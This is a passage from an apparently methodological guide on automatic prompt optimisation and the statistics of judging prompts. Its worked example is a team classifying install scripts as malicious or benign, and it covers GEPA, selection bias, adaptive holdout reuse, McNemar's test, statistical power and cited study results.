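These methods remain in use, and *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists several newer versions. They offer little to the invented team, because its calls are cheap and it lacks labelled scripts. They would be more useful for comparing prompts when a model searches whole programs, where one run can be expensive, or when a person has to read each answer.

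### Programs that write and choose templates

A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes, scores and selects templates automatically. Tony, Pintor and colleagues describe two well-known early optimisers in *Discrete prompt optimization using genetic algorithm for secure Python code generation*. APE has a language model write a pool of instructions, scores them and keeps the best. OPRO shows a model earlier prompts with their scores, asks for better ones, scores those and repeats the process. A third optimiser, MIPROv2, searches for instructions and worked examples together.

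A newer optimiser, GEPA, comes closer to what a careful person does. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems with one or more prompts, which they call modules. The invented team could build such a system with one module that lists what a script does and another that chooses the label. GEPA first splits the labelled cases into feedback cases, which it uses to revise prompts, and a validation set, which it uses to compare them. It then works as follows:

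1. It scores the starting prompts on every validation case.
2. It picks an existing candidate to improve.
3. It runs this candidate on a small batch of feedback cases. It records the model's reasoning and answers, the scores and any written comments, such as an error message or an expert's reason for a label.
4. It picks one module, taking them in turn. A language model reads that module's prompt together with the record, reflects on what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
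5. It runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score hasn't improved, it discards the new version. Otherwise it adds the new version to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, and returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

The unusual part is how GEPA picks the candidate in step 2. Suppose the pool holds three candidates and the validation set four scripts:

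| Candidate | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 | Script 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| C | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 25% |

GEPA excludes B, because A gets every script right that B does, and also script 3. It keeps C, the only candidate that gets script 4 right. A simpler optimiser would keep improving A, whereas GEPA picks A or C at random, in proportion to the number of scripts on which each is best. A therefore has a three in four chance of being improved next, and C has a one in four chance. Improving C could be useful because it may contain the only useful rule about look-alike download addresses, and a revised version could keep that rule while fixing C's other mistakes.

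Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score was 48.8 with the starting prompts. It rose to 54.9 when the optimiser always improved the leading candidate, to 54.0 when it kept the top four, and to 61.3 with GEPA's rule. On a test of following instructions, always improving the leading candidate lowered the score from 36.9 with the starting prompt to 30.4.

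Across the study's six tasks, GEPA raised the average test score from 45.2 to 54.9 for Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while MIPROv2 reached 47.8 and 58.7. The tasks included maths, questions that need several documents to answer, and the protection of private information, but none resembled sorting scripts into malicious and benign. With one-word labels, a candidate can easily be the only one to get some case right by luck, which would make GEPA's rule less useful than it is on tasks with finer scores.

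With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, most of them to score candidates on the validation set. It needed only 79 to 737 runs on the feedback cases used to write new candidates to reach its best results. The invented team could afford this many calls, but it would have to split its 50 scripts between feedback and validation. With 25 in each half, a single script would change a candidate's validation score by four points.

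### Searching for prompts that lead to safer code

Tony and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find instructions that make models write more secure Python. The algorithm began with five short prompts, such as "Generate secure Python code for the following task description", and 36 programming tasks. In each of six rounds, a model wrote code for every task with every prompt, and the algorithm kept the four best prompts and produced new variants of them.

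Some variants came from general rewording, such as translating a prompt into French and back. For others, Tony and colleagues told a model to make the prompt more secure, sometimes giving it a list of the most common warnings about the code so far.

The score came from Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure patterns in Python code without running it. Bandit rates the severity of each warning and its confidence in it from 1 to 3. These two ratings were multiplied and the results added up, with a penalty for code with errors, and the lowest total was best. Tony and colleagues then tested the five best prompts for each model on 114 other tasks and checked the code with Bandit and CodeQL, a similar tool that was not used in the search. The table shows the average number of warnings per program for three of the five models.

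| Model | Tool | Starting prompts | General rewording only | With security rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Bandit | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | CodeQL | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | Bandit | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| | CodeQL | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Bandit | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| | CodeQL | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

For GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder, the security rewrites score much better on both tools. The optimised prompts named specific dangers, such as passwords written into the code or a web server left in debug mode, so they gave the model information that the starting prompts lacked. Some also contained odd leftovers from the search, such as a warning against the password "Thisisasecret!" in one of the five best prompts for DeepSeek-Coder.

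The gains from general rewording are harder to interpret. One of the five best prompts it produced for Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost identical to a starting prompt. Tony and colleagues compared these five with the average of all five starting prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from dropping the weaker starting prompts. For GPT-3.5, general rewording also led to fewer valid programs (459 instead of 551) and shorter ones, and a tool has less to warn about in a short program.

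The GPT-3.5 results also show that optimising a prompt against one scanner can increase the warnings from another. With the security rewrites, Bandit's warnings about weak cryptography fell from 20 to 3, while CodeQL's rose from 51 to 76. The two tools look for different signs of weak cryptography, and the search had used only Bandit. A team that optimises a prompt against one scanner should check the result with another.

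Tony and colleagues also tried each model's prompts on the other four. GPT-4, Gemini and DeepSeek-Coder each did best with prompts containing security rewrites that the program had found using that same model. Some prompts from other models did worse than the plain starting prompts. Prompts transferred better in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. Those that GEPA generated for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points, though prompts generated using GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it more.

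### Choosing the worked examples

A team can also keep the instructions fixed and select the worked examples. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares two selection methods against random selection. Each method gave the model 20 labelled pieces of code before the one it had to judge.

One method picks examples that the model got wrong when it went through the labelled cases, in the hope that they'll correct its weaknesses. The other picks the 20 examples closest to the code being examined. It compares them by turning each piece of code into a list of numbers, using a model trained to give similar code similar numbers. These examples differ for each case, so the team selects a rule for filling a second slot in the template.

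Similar examples worked well for Python. GPT-5-mini correctly judged 58 of 76 functions with no examples, 60 with random examples and 68 with similar ones. On 90 C and C++ functions, it got 48 right with no examples, 54 with random ones and 51 with similar ones. Results on two larger collections of vulnerabilities were mixed, and similar examples gave GPT-5-mini no clear advantage there. Each result comes from a single run, but the gain of eight Python functions over random selection is large enough to make the method worth trying.

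Examples drawn from a model's own mistakes mostly changed how readily it labeled code vulnerable. On the C and C++ functions, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder labeled everything safe when it had no examples and everything vulnerable when it had 20 of its own mistakes. Its F1 rose from 0 to 67%, while its accuracy stayed at 50%. The switch probably happened because a model that labels everything safe makes mistakes only on vulnerable code, so the examples tend to have the same label. Selecting by F1 would have favored these examples over the alternatives for this model, even though they didn't help it tell vulnerable code from safe code.

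Similar examples could suit install scripts, because attackers often reuse their code. The invented team could draw these examples from its 50 development scripts. When it scores the method on those same scripts, it has to remove each script from the pool before searching for similar ones. Otherwise the closest match would be the script itself, with the correct label attached.

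## Why the winning template's development score is too high

Suppose all 20 of the invented team's templates are equally good, and each would be right on 70% of a very large number of install scripts. The team, which doesn't know this, runs them on its 50 development scripts, where some score above 70% and some below by chance, and picks the one with the highest score. That score will be about 82% on average, but the chosen template will still be right on 70% of new scripts.

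The 12 extra points are selection bias, the average amount by which the winner's score on the cases used to choose it exceeds its true accuracy. This bias can arise without any dishonesty. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) points out that a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development.

Picking the template with the highest score is still sensible. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes choosing an option from estimating how good it is, and suggests that plain averages should work well for choosing. The team's mistake would be to treat the 82% development score as an accurate estimate of the template's performance.

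### The arithmetic for 20 templates

The standard error of a score measures how far the chance selection of cases typically moves it from the true accuracy. For a true accuracy p and n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.7 and n = 50, this gives √(0.21/50), or 6.5 percentage points. A single template that is 70% accurate will therefore score between about 63% and 77% on roughly two thirds of sets of 50 scripts.

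The highest of 20 such scores will usually come from the upper end of that range or beyond. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of K scores lies κ standard errors above the true accuracy on average, where

κ = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives this integral in a more general form. A computer can evaluate it easily, and the result is 1.16 for 5 templates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. For the invented team, the excess is 1.87 × 6.5, or about 12 points. A popular shortcut replaces κ with √(2 ln K), but this gives 2.45 for 20 templates, which is much too high.

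The scores of real templates aren't independent, because all of them ran on the same scripts. A script with an obvious password thief is easy under any wording, and a set with many such scripts raises every score. This shared luck doesn't help any one template win, and over many sets it averages out to zero. Only the part of the error that differs between templates inflates the winner's score. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two templates, the formula becomes

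average excess = κ × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

The last factor follows from a result in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962). With a correlation of 0.6, the team's excess falls from 12 points to about 8. That correlation is realistic for rewordings, since the three new versions of template 4 changed the outcome on only five or six of the 50 scripts, which corresponds to correlations between 0.6 and 0.7.

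The table shows how far the winning template's development score exceeds its true accuracy on average, in percentage points, when every template is 70% accurate. The first number in each cell is for independent errors, and the second is for errors with a correlation of 0.6.

| Templates tried | 50 cases | 150 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 / 4.8 | 4.4 / 2.8 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| 20 | 12.1 / 7.7 | 7.0 / 4.4 | 2.7 / 1.7 |
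| 100 | 16.3 / 10.3 | 9.4 / 5.9 | 3.6 / 2.3 |

Trying 100 templates instead of 5 only about doubles the excess, while testing on 1,000 labelled scripts instead of 50 cuts it by more than three quarters. Labelling more scripts therefore does more to make the score trustworthy than trying fewer templates.

### When some templates really are better

The first draft was clearly worse than template 4, so the team's templates differ in true accuracy and part of the winner's lead is real. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) calculate the real share of the lead as the variance of the true accuracies divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of each template's own error.

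Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 70%, and the errors again have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the true accuracies is 25, and the variance of each template's own error is 0.4 × 42, or about 17. The winner will score about 82%, as before, but its true accuracy will be about 77%, and the five-point difference is due to luck.

A team can roughly estimate this split from its own log. If its 20 scores average 71% with a standard deviation of 6 points, the variance is 36. Subtracting 17 for the templates' own errors leaves 19, so a little over half of the winner's lead over the average is probably real. A winner at 82% would then have an estimated accuracy of about 77%. This estimate is quite uncertain with so few cases. It also leaves out the luck that all the templates share, which has a standard error of five points here, so a particularly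 easy set of scripts could still make every score too high.

Selecting on a noisy score was a known problem long before anyone selected prompts. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied classifiers whose settings are tuned by trying many values. They show that low variance in the selection score matters at least as much as unbiasedness, the property researchers often praise. An unbiased score is right on average for any one candidate. The team's development score, for example, is unbiased for each of the 20 templates but still too high for the one that wins.

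### A guarantee for templates fixed in advance

The average excess doesn't tell the team how large the error could be if it is unlucky. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard guarantee for a list of classifiers that someone fixed before seeing any results. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one template's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to any of K templates is at most K times as large. Setting that equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

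ε = √(ln(K/δ) / (2n))

With 20 templates, 50 scripts and δ = 0.05, ε is about 24 points. So the team can be at least 95% sure that none of its 20 scores is more than 24 points too high, and this holds for the winner too. (Blum and Hardt's version also covers scores that are too low, which raises the figure to 26 points.)

This bound is loose. If the 20 templates were all 70% accurate and made independent errors, the winner would score more than 86%, 16 points too high, only about 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality allows for any true accuracy, including 50%, where scores vary most, and it overstates the risk even there. Multiplying by K also treats the templates' errors as if they never occurred together, but similar templates tend to be lucky on the same scripts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar predictions, and that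 this similarity lets researchers reuse a test set more often before its scores become misleading.

The bound has the advantage of requiring no estimate of the correlation or of the true accuracies. It does require that the scripts be a random sample of those the team will meet in real use, and that the list of templates be independent of the scripts. The second condition no longer held once the team began reading its errors.

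### Revising after reading the errors

The team wrote template 3 to fix the false alarms it had seen from template 2. With a different set of 50 scripts, it would have seen different errors and might have written a different template 3. A guarantee therefore has to cover every template the team might have written, not only the 20 it wrote.

This number grows quickly. Suppose the team learns only whether the score went up after each run, and writes its next template accordingly. There are then two possible second templates, four possible third ones, and about a million possible templates over the whole series of 20. Putting a million into the formula raises the bound from 24 points to 41, which is useless for a template that is 70% accurate, because its score can't be more than 30 points too high. Someone who reads the errors learns far more from each run, which makes the number of possible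 templates, and therefore the bound, even larger.

In the extreme case, a team could paste all 50 scripts and their labels into the template. The template would then score close to 100% on the development set but might do no better than before on new scripts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of work adaptive because each step depends on the results of earlier steps on the same data. To show how much harm this can do, the paper simulates an analyst with a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 cases each. Every case had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no rule could be right more than half the time on new cases. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into one rule, which scored over 63% on the holdout set. Ordinary sampling error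 can't explain a gap of 13 points, because a single score on 10,000 cases has a standard error of only half a point. The score was too high because the analyst had used the holdout set to select attributes.

Blum and Hardt describe a similar trick for winning a machine-learning competition. Suppose the team applied it to their 50 scripts, starting with 100 templates that produce random labels. The best template would score about 68% on average. But if the team kept every template that got at least half of the scripts right and combined their labels by majority vote, the result would score nearly 80% on the same scripts and still 50% on new ones. People do something similar, though less deliberately, when they merge the rules from their highest-scoring templates into one template.

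A team working by trial and error also tends to keep edits that only seem to help. Suppose an edit lowers true accuracy by one standard error of the measured change, and the team keeps it only if the score rises. Hu and Tang calculate that when such an edit is kept, the measured change exceeds the true change by 1.53 standard errors on average. This is about eight percentage points if the team tests on 50 scripts and the edit changes the outcome on 15% of them.

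Continued tuning can make the result worse. Cawley and Talbot created 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases each and had a program adjust a classifier's settings over 100 steps to reduce its estimated error. The estimate fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the program fitted the settings to chance features of the sample. These numbers don't transfer to prompts, because the steps don't correspond to prompt edits. But the team couldn't see such a turning point in its log either, because its development score would keep rising.

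Reusing the same scripts can also lead a team to reject a better template. If template 4 owes five of its points to luck, a new version that is really three points better may score lower, and the team will discard it. Hu and Tang suspect that this makes programs that revise their own prompts less likely to later adopt a version that isn't really better, but also makes them keep a lucky template too long. They found results that fit this explanation but didn't test it directly.

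### Ways to reuse cases more safely

If the list of templates is fixed, Cawley and Talbot advise repeating the whole selection as part of the test. The invented team could divide its 50 scripts into five groups of ten. It would choose the best of the 20 templates on 40 scripts, score that template on the ten left out, and repeat this for each group. The average of the five scores has no selection bias, because the ten scripts used for scoring are never among the 40 used for that choice.

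Different rounds may choose different templates, so the average describes the team's way of choosing, not any single template. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that this is often the more useful quantity. They distinguish the candidate that looked best on the available cases from the accuracy to expect from running the same search again and using its result on new cases. But repeated splitting can't help a team that wrote its templates after reading errors on all 50 scripts, because the ten scripts left out in each round have already influenced the wording.

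Another approach is to limit what people learn from the test cases. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which compares each score on the training set with the score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns little about the holdout set. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%.

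The method is not practical for 150 scripts. The published theorem would require over a million cases to guarantee, with 95% probability, that 20 adaptive scores all stay within ten points of the truth, even if the two scores were far apart only once. Dwork and colleagues' simulation worked with much less cautious settings, but it still used 10,000 cases.

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is easier to imitate. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In one version, the margin is a standard error of the difference between the two scores. A colleague of the team could keep the labels of the 150 scripts and apply this rule. If an edit changes the outcome on 15% of the scripts, a new template would have to get at least five more right than the previous best before the team learned its score. The team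 would be less likely to choose a template because of a small random difference, but the final score would still come from scripts that had influenced its choices. With so few scripts, it is simpler and safer to use the 150 only once, after the team has chosen its template.

### Comparing two templates on the same cases

Teams often care more about whether one template beats another than about its exact accuracy. If both templates ran on the same scripts, only the scripts that exactly one template got right help to compare them. If the templates were equally good, each of these scripts would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. This probability is called the p-value, and by convention people call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

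The comparison of template 4 with version A, which lost four scripts and gained two, has a p-value of 0.69 under this test. The definition of "benign" in template 3 corrected seven scripts and broke two, which looks much better, but the p-value is still 0.18. With five changed scripts, even a split of five to none gives a p-value of 0.06, so at least six scripts must change before the result can be significant.

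Researchers can calculate such limits before collecting results. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within what their users authorised, uses this test on 45 scenarios and lists the smallest significant imbalance for each number of changed outcomes. For example, if ten outcomes change, the result is significant only if at least nine change in the same direction, which is a difference of 18 percentage points on 45 scenarios.

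Comparing two templates script by script on the same set removes the luck they share from which scripts were drawn. If two templates each score 70% on separate sets of 50 scripts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about nine percentage points. If they are tested on the same 50 scripts and 15% of the scripts change outcome between templates, the standard error is about 5.5 points.

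In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to find methods that work with 15 to 100 cases. For comparing two prompts with right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends mid-p, a slightly less cautious form of McNemar's test, which would lower the p-value for the definition of "benign" from 0.18 to 0.11. For a single accuracy, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of plausible values. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the cases, because they were almost always too narrow with so few cases. For template 4's 41 of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 69% to 90%. This range accounts only for sampling error, not for picking the best of 20 templates.

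### Many comparisons

Suppose the team compares each of its 19 later templates with the first draft. If all the templates were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 limit by the number of comparisons. The limit becomes 0.05/19, or 0.0026, and a template would need at least ten changed scripts to meet it, even if all of them favoured it.

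Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Arawjo recommends other methods that lose less power when the comparisons are strongly related, as they are for templates tested on the same scripts. One of these, by Romano and Wolf, is for 30 or more cases.

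The correction has to cover every comparison, including those with templates the team discarded. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for such tests, ranks nine models by their scores on a knowledge test as an example. It highlights only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but corrects for all 36 possible pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant.

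None of these corrections solves the problem of adaptive revision. *PACE* (2026) proposes a test for programs that revise their own prompts. The test examines changed cases one at a time and accepts a new version once there is enough evidence. It limits the chance of wrongly accepting any one candidate, but not the chance of a mistake somewhere in a long series. At a limit of 5%, a program that tried 100 useless edits could accept up to five of them on average. Hu and Tang add that even the limit for one candidate fails if the program first picks the best of several candidates or reuses cases in later rounds.

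The comparison is much simpler on the 150 held-out scripts. The team chooses its template on the development set, then runs that template and the first draft on the held-out scripts and compares the results with a single McNemar's test. The test needs no correction because the team made all its choices before seeing these scripts.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Even a clean test can easily miss a real improvement. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. As *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, the power of a paired comparison depends on the number of cases, the size of the difference and how often the two systems agree. If c is the share of cases that change outcome and g is the true gain, the number of cases needed for 80% power at the usual limit of 0.05 is about

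n = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − g²))² / g²

If the gain is five points and 15% of cases change outcome, this comes to about 470 cases. Around 70 of them would change, 47 for the better and 23 for the worse. A slightly simpler formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives 463.

With its 150 held-out scripts, the invented team has only about a one in three chance of detecting a true gain of five points. For an 80% chance, the true gain would have to be about nine points. On the 50 development scripts, even a true gain of 15 points would be significant only 78% of the time, and that assumes every script whose result changed went from wrong to right. So when the difference between two similar templates isn't significant, the team has very little evidence about whether they are equally good.

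The number of cases needed depends most on the size of the gain. A gain of ten points would need only about 115 cases, but a gain of two points would need about 2,900. The number also rises when more cases change outcome. One of Kotawala's examples also has a five-point gain (from 60% to 65%), but it needs 1,028 cases because about a third of them change outcome. Correcting for 19 comparisons with the Bonferroni limit would raise the number of scripts the team needs from 470 to nearly 900.

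Kotawala warns that it is easy to underestimate the number of cases needed when using a standard calculator. Some calculators return the number for each of two separate groups. Multiplying this by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing gives only about half the cases the comparison needs, or 515 instead of 1,028 in the same example.

Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces run-to-run variation, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of answers per question in its sample-size formula. But more cases are still needed to reduce the error that comes from the choice of cases.

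### Three problems that people call overfitting

Prompt overfitting means that gains on the development set do not appear on new cases. It has several possible causes, and each needs a different remedy.

A lucky winner's development score is too high only because the team picked the highest of many noisy scores. The template's text may be fine. Its accuracy on new scripts from the same source will probably fall towards the candidates' average, so the team needs to score it on new scripts but has no reason to rewrite it.

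A template is faulty if its text fits particular development cases, such as a rule that calls every download from a GitHub release page benign. This fault can appear even if the team writes only one template, so the formula for the best of 20 doesn't cover it. To find such text, the team can read the template and ask whether each rule would make sense to someone who had never seen the 50 scripts. It can also delete a suspicious rule and compare the two versions on new scripts.

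The held-out set may not reveal that the development set differs from real use, because the team drew both from the same collection. If that collection contains mostly old attacks, a template that recognises only those will do well on both sets and then fail on this year's attacks. The calculations above assume that the cases are a random sample of the ones the system will meet. A larger collection of the same kind would not make that true, and neither would a better way of splitting it. The team would have to label a sample of the scripts that its developers are about to install. If about one in 74 of these is malicious, the team would need around 1,850 scripts to find 25 attacks.

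## Whether chosen templates keep their gains on new cases

The invented team's 82% probably overstates template 4's accuracy, but the tuning may still have helped. Suppose that on all install scripts the first draft would be right 56% of the time, as it was on the development scripts, and template 4 would be right 75% of the time. Template 4's score would then fall by seven points on new scripts, but 19 of the 26 points the team gained would remain. For someone deciding whether to tune a prompt, the size of the remaining gain matters more than the exact score.

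### Why a short prompt should hardly overfit

A prompt tuned on a large set of labelled cases often does almost as well on new ones. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, attribute this to the small number of plausible prompts. A neural network with billions of parameters can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. There are far fewer short, sensible prompts than possible settings of those parameters, so it is very unlikely that any of the prompts would match the accidental features of a large sample.

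Their argument extends the guarantee for a fixed list of K templates. That guarantee allows a small probability δ that some score is far too high, and gives each template an equal share of it, δ/K. But the shares don't have to be equal. Before looking at any cases, someone can give every possible prompt a share in proportion to P, its probability under a language model. An ordinary sentence then gets a much larger share than a string of gibberish, and ln K in the formula becomes ln(1/P). The unit of this quantity is the nat. A prompt of 60 nats has a probability of e^−60, or about one in 10^26. Akinwande and colleagues use a slightly looser version, which follows from a more general theorem:

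error on new cases ≤ error on the cases used + √((ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every prompt at once. Unlike the guarantee for a fixed list, it therefore covers the chosen prompt even if someone wrote it after reading errors on the same cases. It requires that P not depend on the cases and that the classifying model not have been trained on them.

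For a 60-nat prompt and δ = 0.05, the square root is 8.6 percentage points with 5,000 cases and 83 points with 50. With 50 cases, a template that is wrong on 18% of the team's scripts could therefore, by this formula, be wrong on every new one. The formula allows for this because 50 yes-or-no labels take only 50 × ln 2 = 35 nats to write down, so a 60-nat prompt could contain the answers for the whole development set in coded form.

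The experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by choosing which of several short texts best describes it. A program wrote these texts one word or word fragment at a time, each time adding the one that most improved accuracy on the training images. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting prompts had an error of 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on new ones, and the formula guaranteed an error of at most 6.3% on new images. When the researchers gave some of the training images random labels, accuracy fell on the training images too, so the prompts could not memorise the false labels.

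The results were much worse with 20 images per class, or 200 in total. The error was 2.0% on those images and 13.8% on new ones, and the guaranteed upper bound on the error for new images was 63.4%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same 200 images had an error of 3.8% on new ones, even though its bound was above 100% and so guaranteed nothing. A useless bound is therefore not evidence that a classifier has overfitted. Unlike CLIP's prompts, which couldn't contain any of the training images, a template for a language model can contain development cases and their labels.

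### Guarantees for a few hundred cases

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get a useful guarantee from 150 to 300 labelled comments, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to classify as hate speech or not. They gave the language model that supplies P a sentence about the task to read first, which made sensible prompts less surprising to it. The surprisal of "Does this input contain hate speech?" fell from 39.6 to 26.9 nats. They also had an optimiser search for the prompt with the lowest guaranteed error instead of the lowest training error, so that unusual wording was penalised. A different version of the formula, which gives better results when few training cases are wrong, also helped.

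The search selected "Is this hate speech?", at 17.4 nats. With 90% confidence, the formula guaranteed an error of at most 46.8%, barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The prompt's error on test comments was 11.2%.

Ordinary tuning, for accuracy alone, produced a 30-word question about hatred towards groups "with the intent to cause harm or marginalize". It had an error of 8.7% on the training comments but 14.1% on the test comments, hardly better than the untuned question's 14.5%. The short question had a higher error on the training comments, 13.1%, but did better on the test comments. The confidence intervals of all the test results overlap, so this ranking could be due to chance. Still, it is a reason to prefer the shorter, plainer template when two score about the same on the development set.

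The 30-word question had 83 nats. At the same rate, the invented team's roughly 80-word template would have about 220, and the 2023 formula would leave a margin of about 15 points even with 5,000 scripts. For a template of normal length and a few dozen cases, only a test on new cases can show how much of the gain is real.

### Gains measured on two dozen cases

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tuned a system that searches news articles and writes reports with citations. The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They used the optimiser GEPA, which has a model rewrite prompts after reading the system's mistakes. Each report got a score from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right one scored according to how well the cited pages supported the claims. GEPA used 24 tasks for feedback and 24 others to choose among candidate prompts.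 The test used another 500 tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

The researchers ran the whole search three times, changing only the random choices.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 76% |

All three gains on the test tasks were statistically significant, so the tuning worked. But in the first run, the validation gain was more than twice the test gain. The share of the validation gain that remained on the test tasks also varied too much between runs to give a reliable correction factor.

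Lumer and colleagues attribute the losses to choosing a winner from a small sample with noisy grades, and their figures are consistent with this. In the first run, the gain varied between test tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. GEPA picked the rewrite with the highest such average out of six, so one would expect the average to overstate that rewrite's true gain by around 0.1.

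In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), accuracy on 24 development cases did not distinguish a better set of prompts from a worse one. Three copies of GPT-5.5 with different roles judged whether evidence supported a claim, and a fixed rule combined their votes. An optimiser similar to GEPA rewrote the prompts for the roles, starting with a different role each time. Two of the resulting versions each got 16 of the 24 cases right (66.7%), one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out cases, one of these versions scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, compared with 53.3% for the original prompts.

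The difference between the tied versions is unlikely to be chance. The better one was right on every held-out case that any alternative got right, including ten that the worse one got wrong. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002 for this ten-to-zero split. The two were the best and worst of seven alternatives, but multiplying the p-value by 21, the number of possible pairs, still gives only 0.04.

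The gain over the original prompts is less certain. The better version got seven cases right that the original prompts had got wrong, and made no new errors, for a p-value of 0.016. But Ji had tested seven alternatives, and adjusting for this raises the p-value to about 0.11. In a replication, also with 120 cases, the gain was five points with a p-value of 0.031. That comparison involved one version, already the favourite, so it arguably needs no adjustment for the other six. However, the original prompts' score moved by about 3.3 points when Ji reran them.

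The gain, if it is real, comes from replacing abstentions with labels, not from better judgement. In all seven corrected cases, the original prompts had led the system to abstain, and the new wording told it to choose a label when support was missing. The scoring counts an abstention as an error, so choosing a label instead can only help the score. The gain should carry over to new cases under the same scoring, but a security team that sends abstentions to an analyst might not want it.

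*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) offers a broader sample. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two older and cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, on tasks in law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. In the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation cases and 5.2 points on the test cases, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to the test cases. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test, and the other three each got one fewer test case right. Some loss is unsurprising because the optimiser had also seen the validation cases as feedback. Most of the test sets had fewer than 70 cases.

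Tuning on even fewer cases can sharply reduce accuracy on new ones. In *BayesPO*, Zhou and Ou (2026) started from prompts that another optimiser had written for 24 simple language tasks. Their program then replaced words one at a time, looking for prompts that read fluently and made the right answers to six examples more probable. Average test accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but fell on nine of the tasks. On one of them it dropped from 81% to 49%, although the new prompt fitted the six examples far better by the program's own measure. According to Zhou and Ou, the new prompt contained a length requirement that suited the six examples but not the other cases.

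More than two thirds of the average gain came from a single task, finding the second letter of a word, where accuracy rose from 10% to 63%. The old prompt had mistakenly specified the second-to-last letter. Without this task, the average gain would have been about one point. Tuning on six examples corrected this faulty instruction but did little to improve instructions that were already sound.

### Answers copied into the prompt

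A reader of the winning prompt from Lumer and colleagues' first run would probably instead blame its disappointing test result on memorised answers, which made up nearly half of the prompt's words. GEPA had added sections of "known facts" that paired questions from the feedback tasks with their answers, such as the date of a central bank's policy decision.

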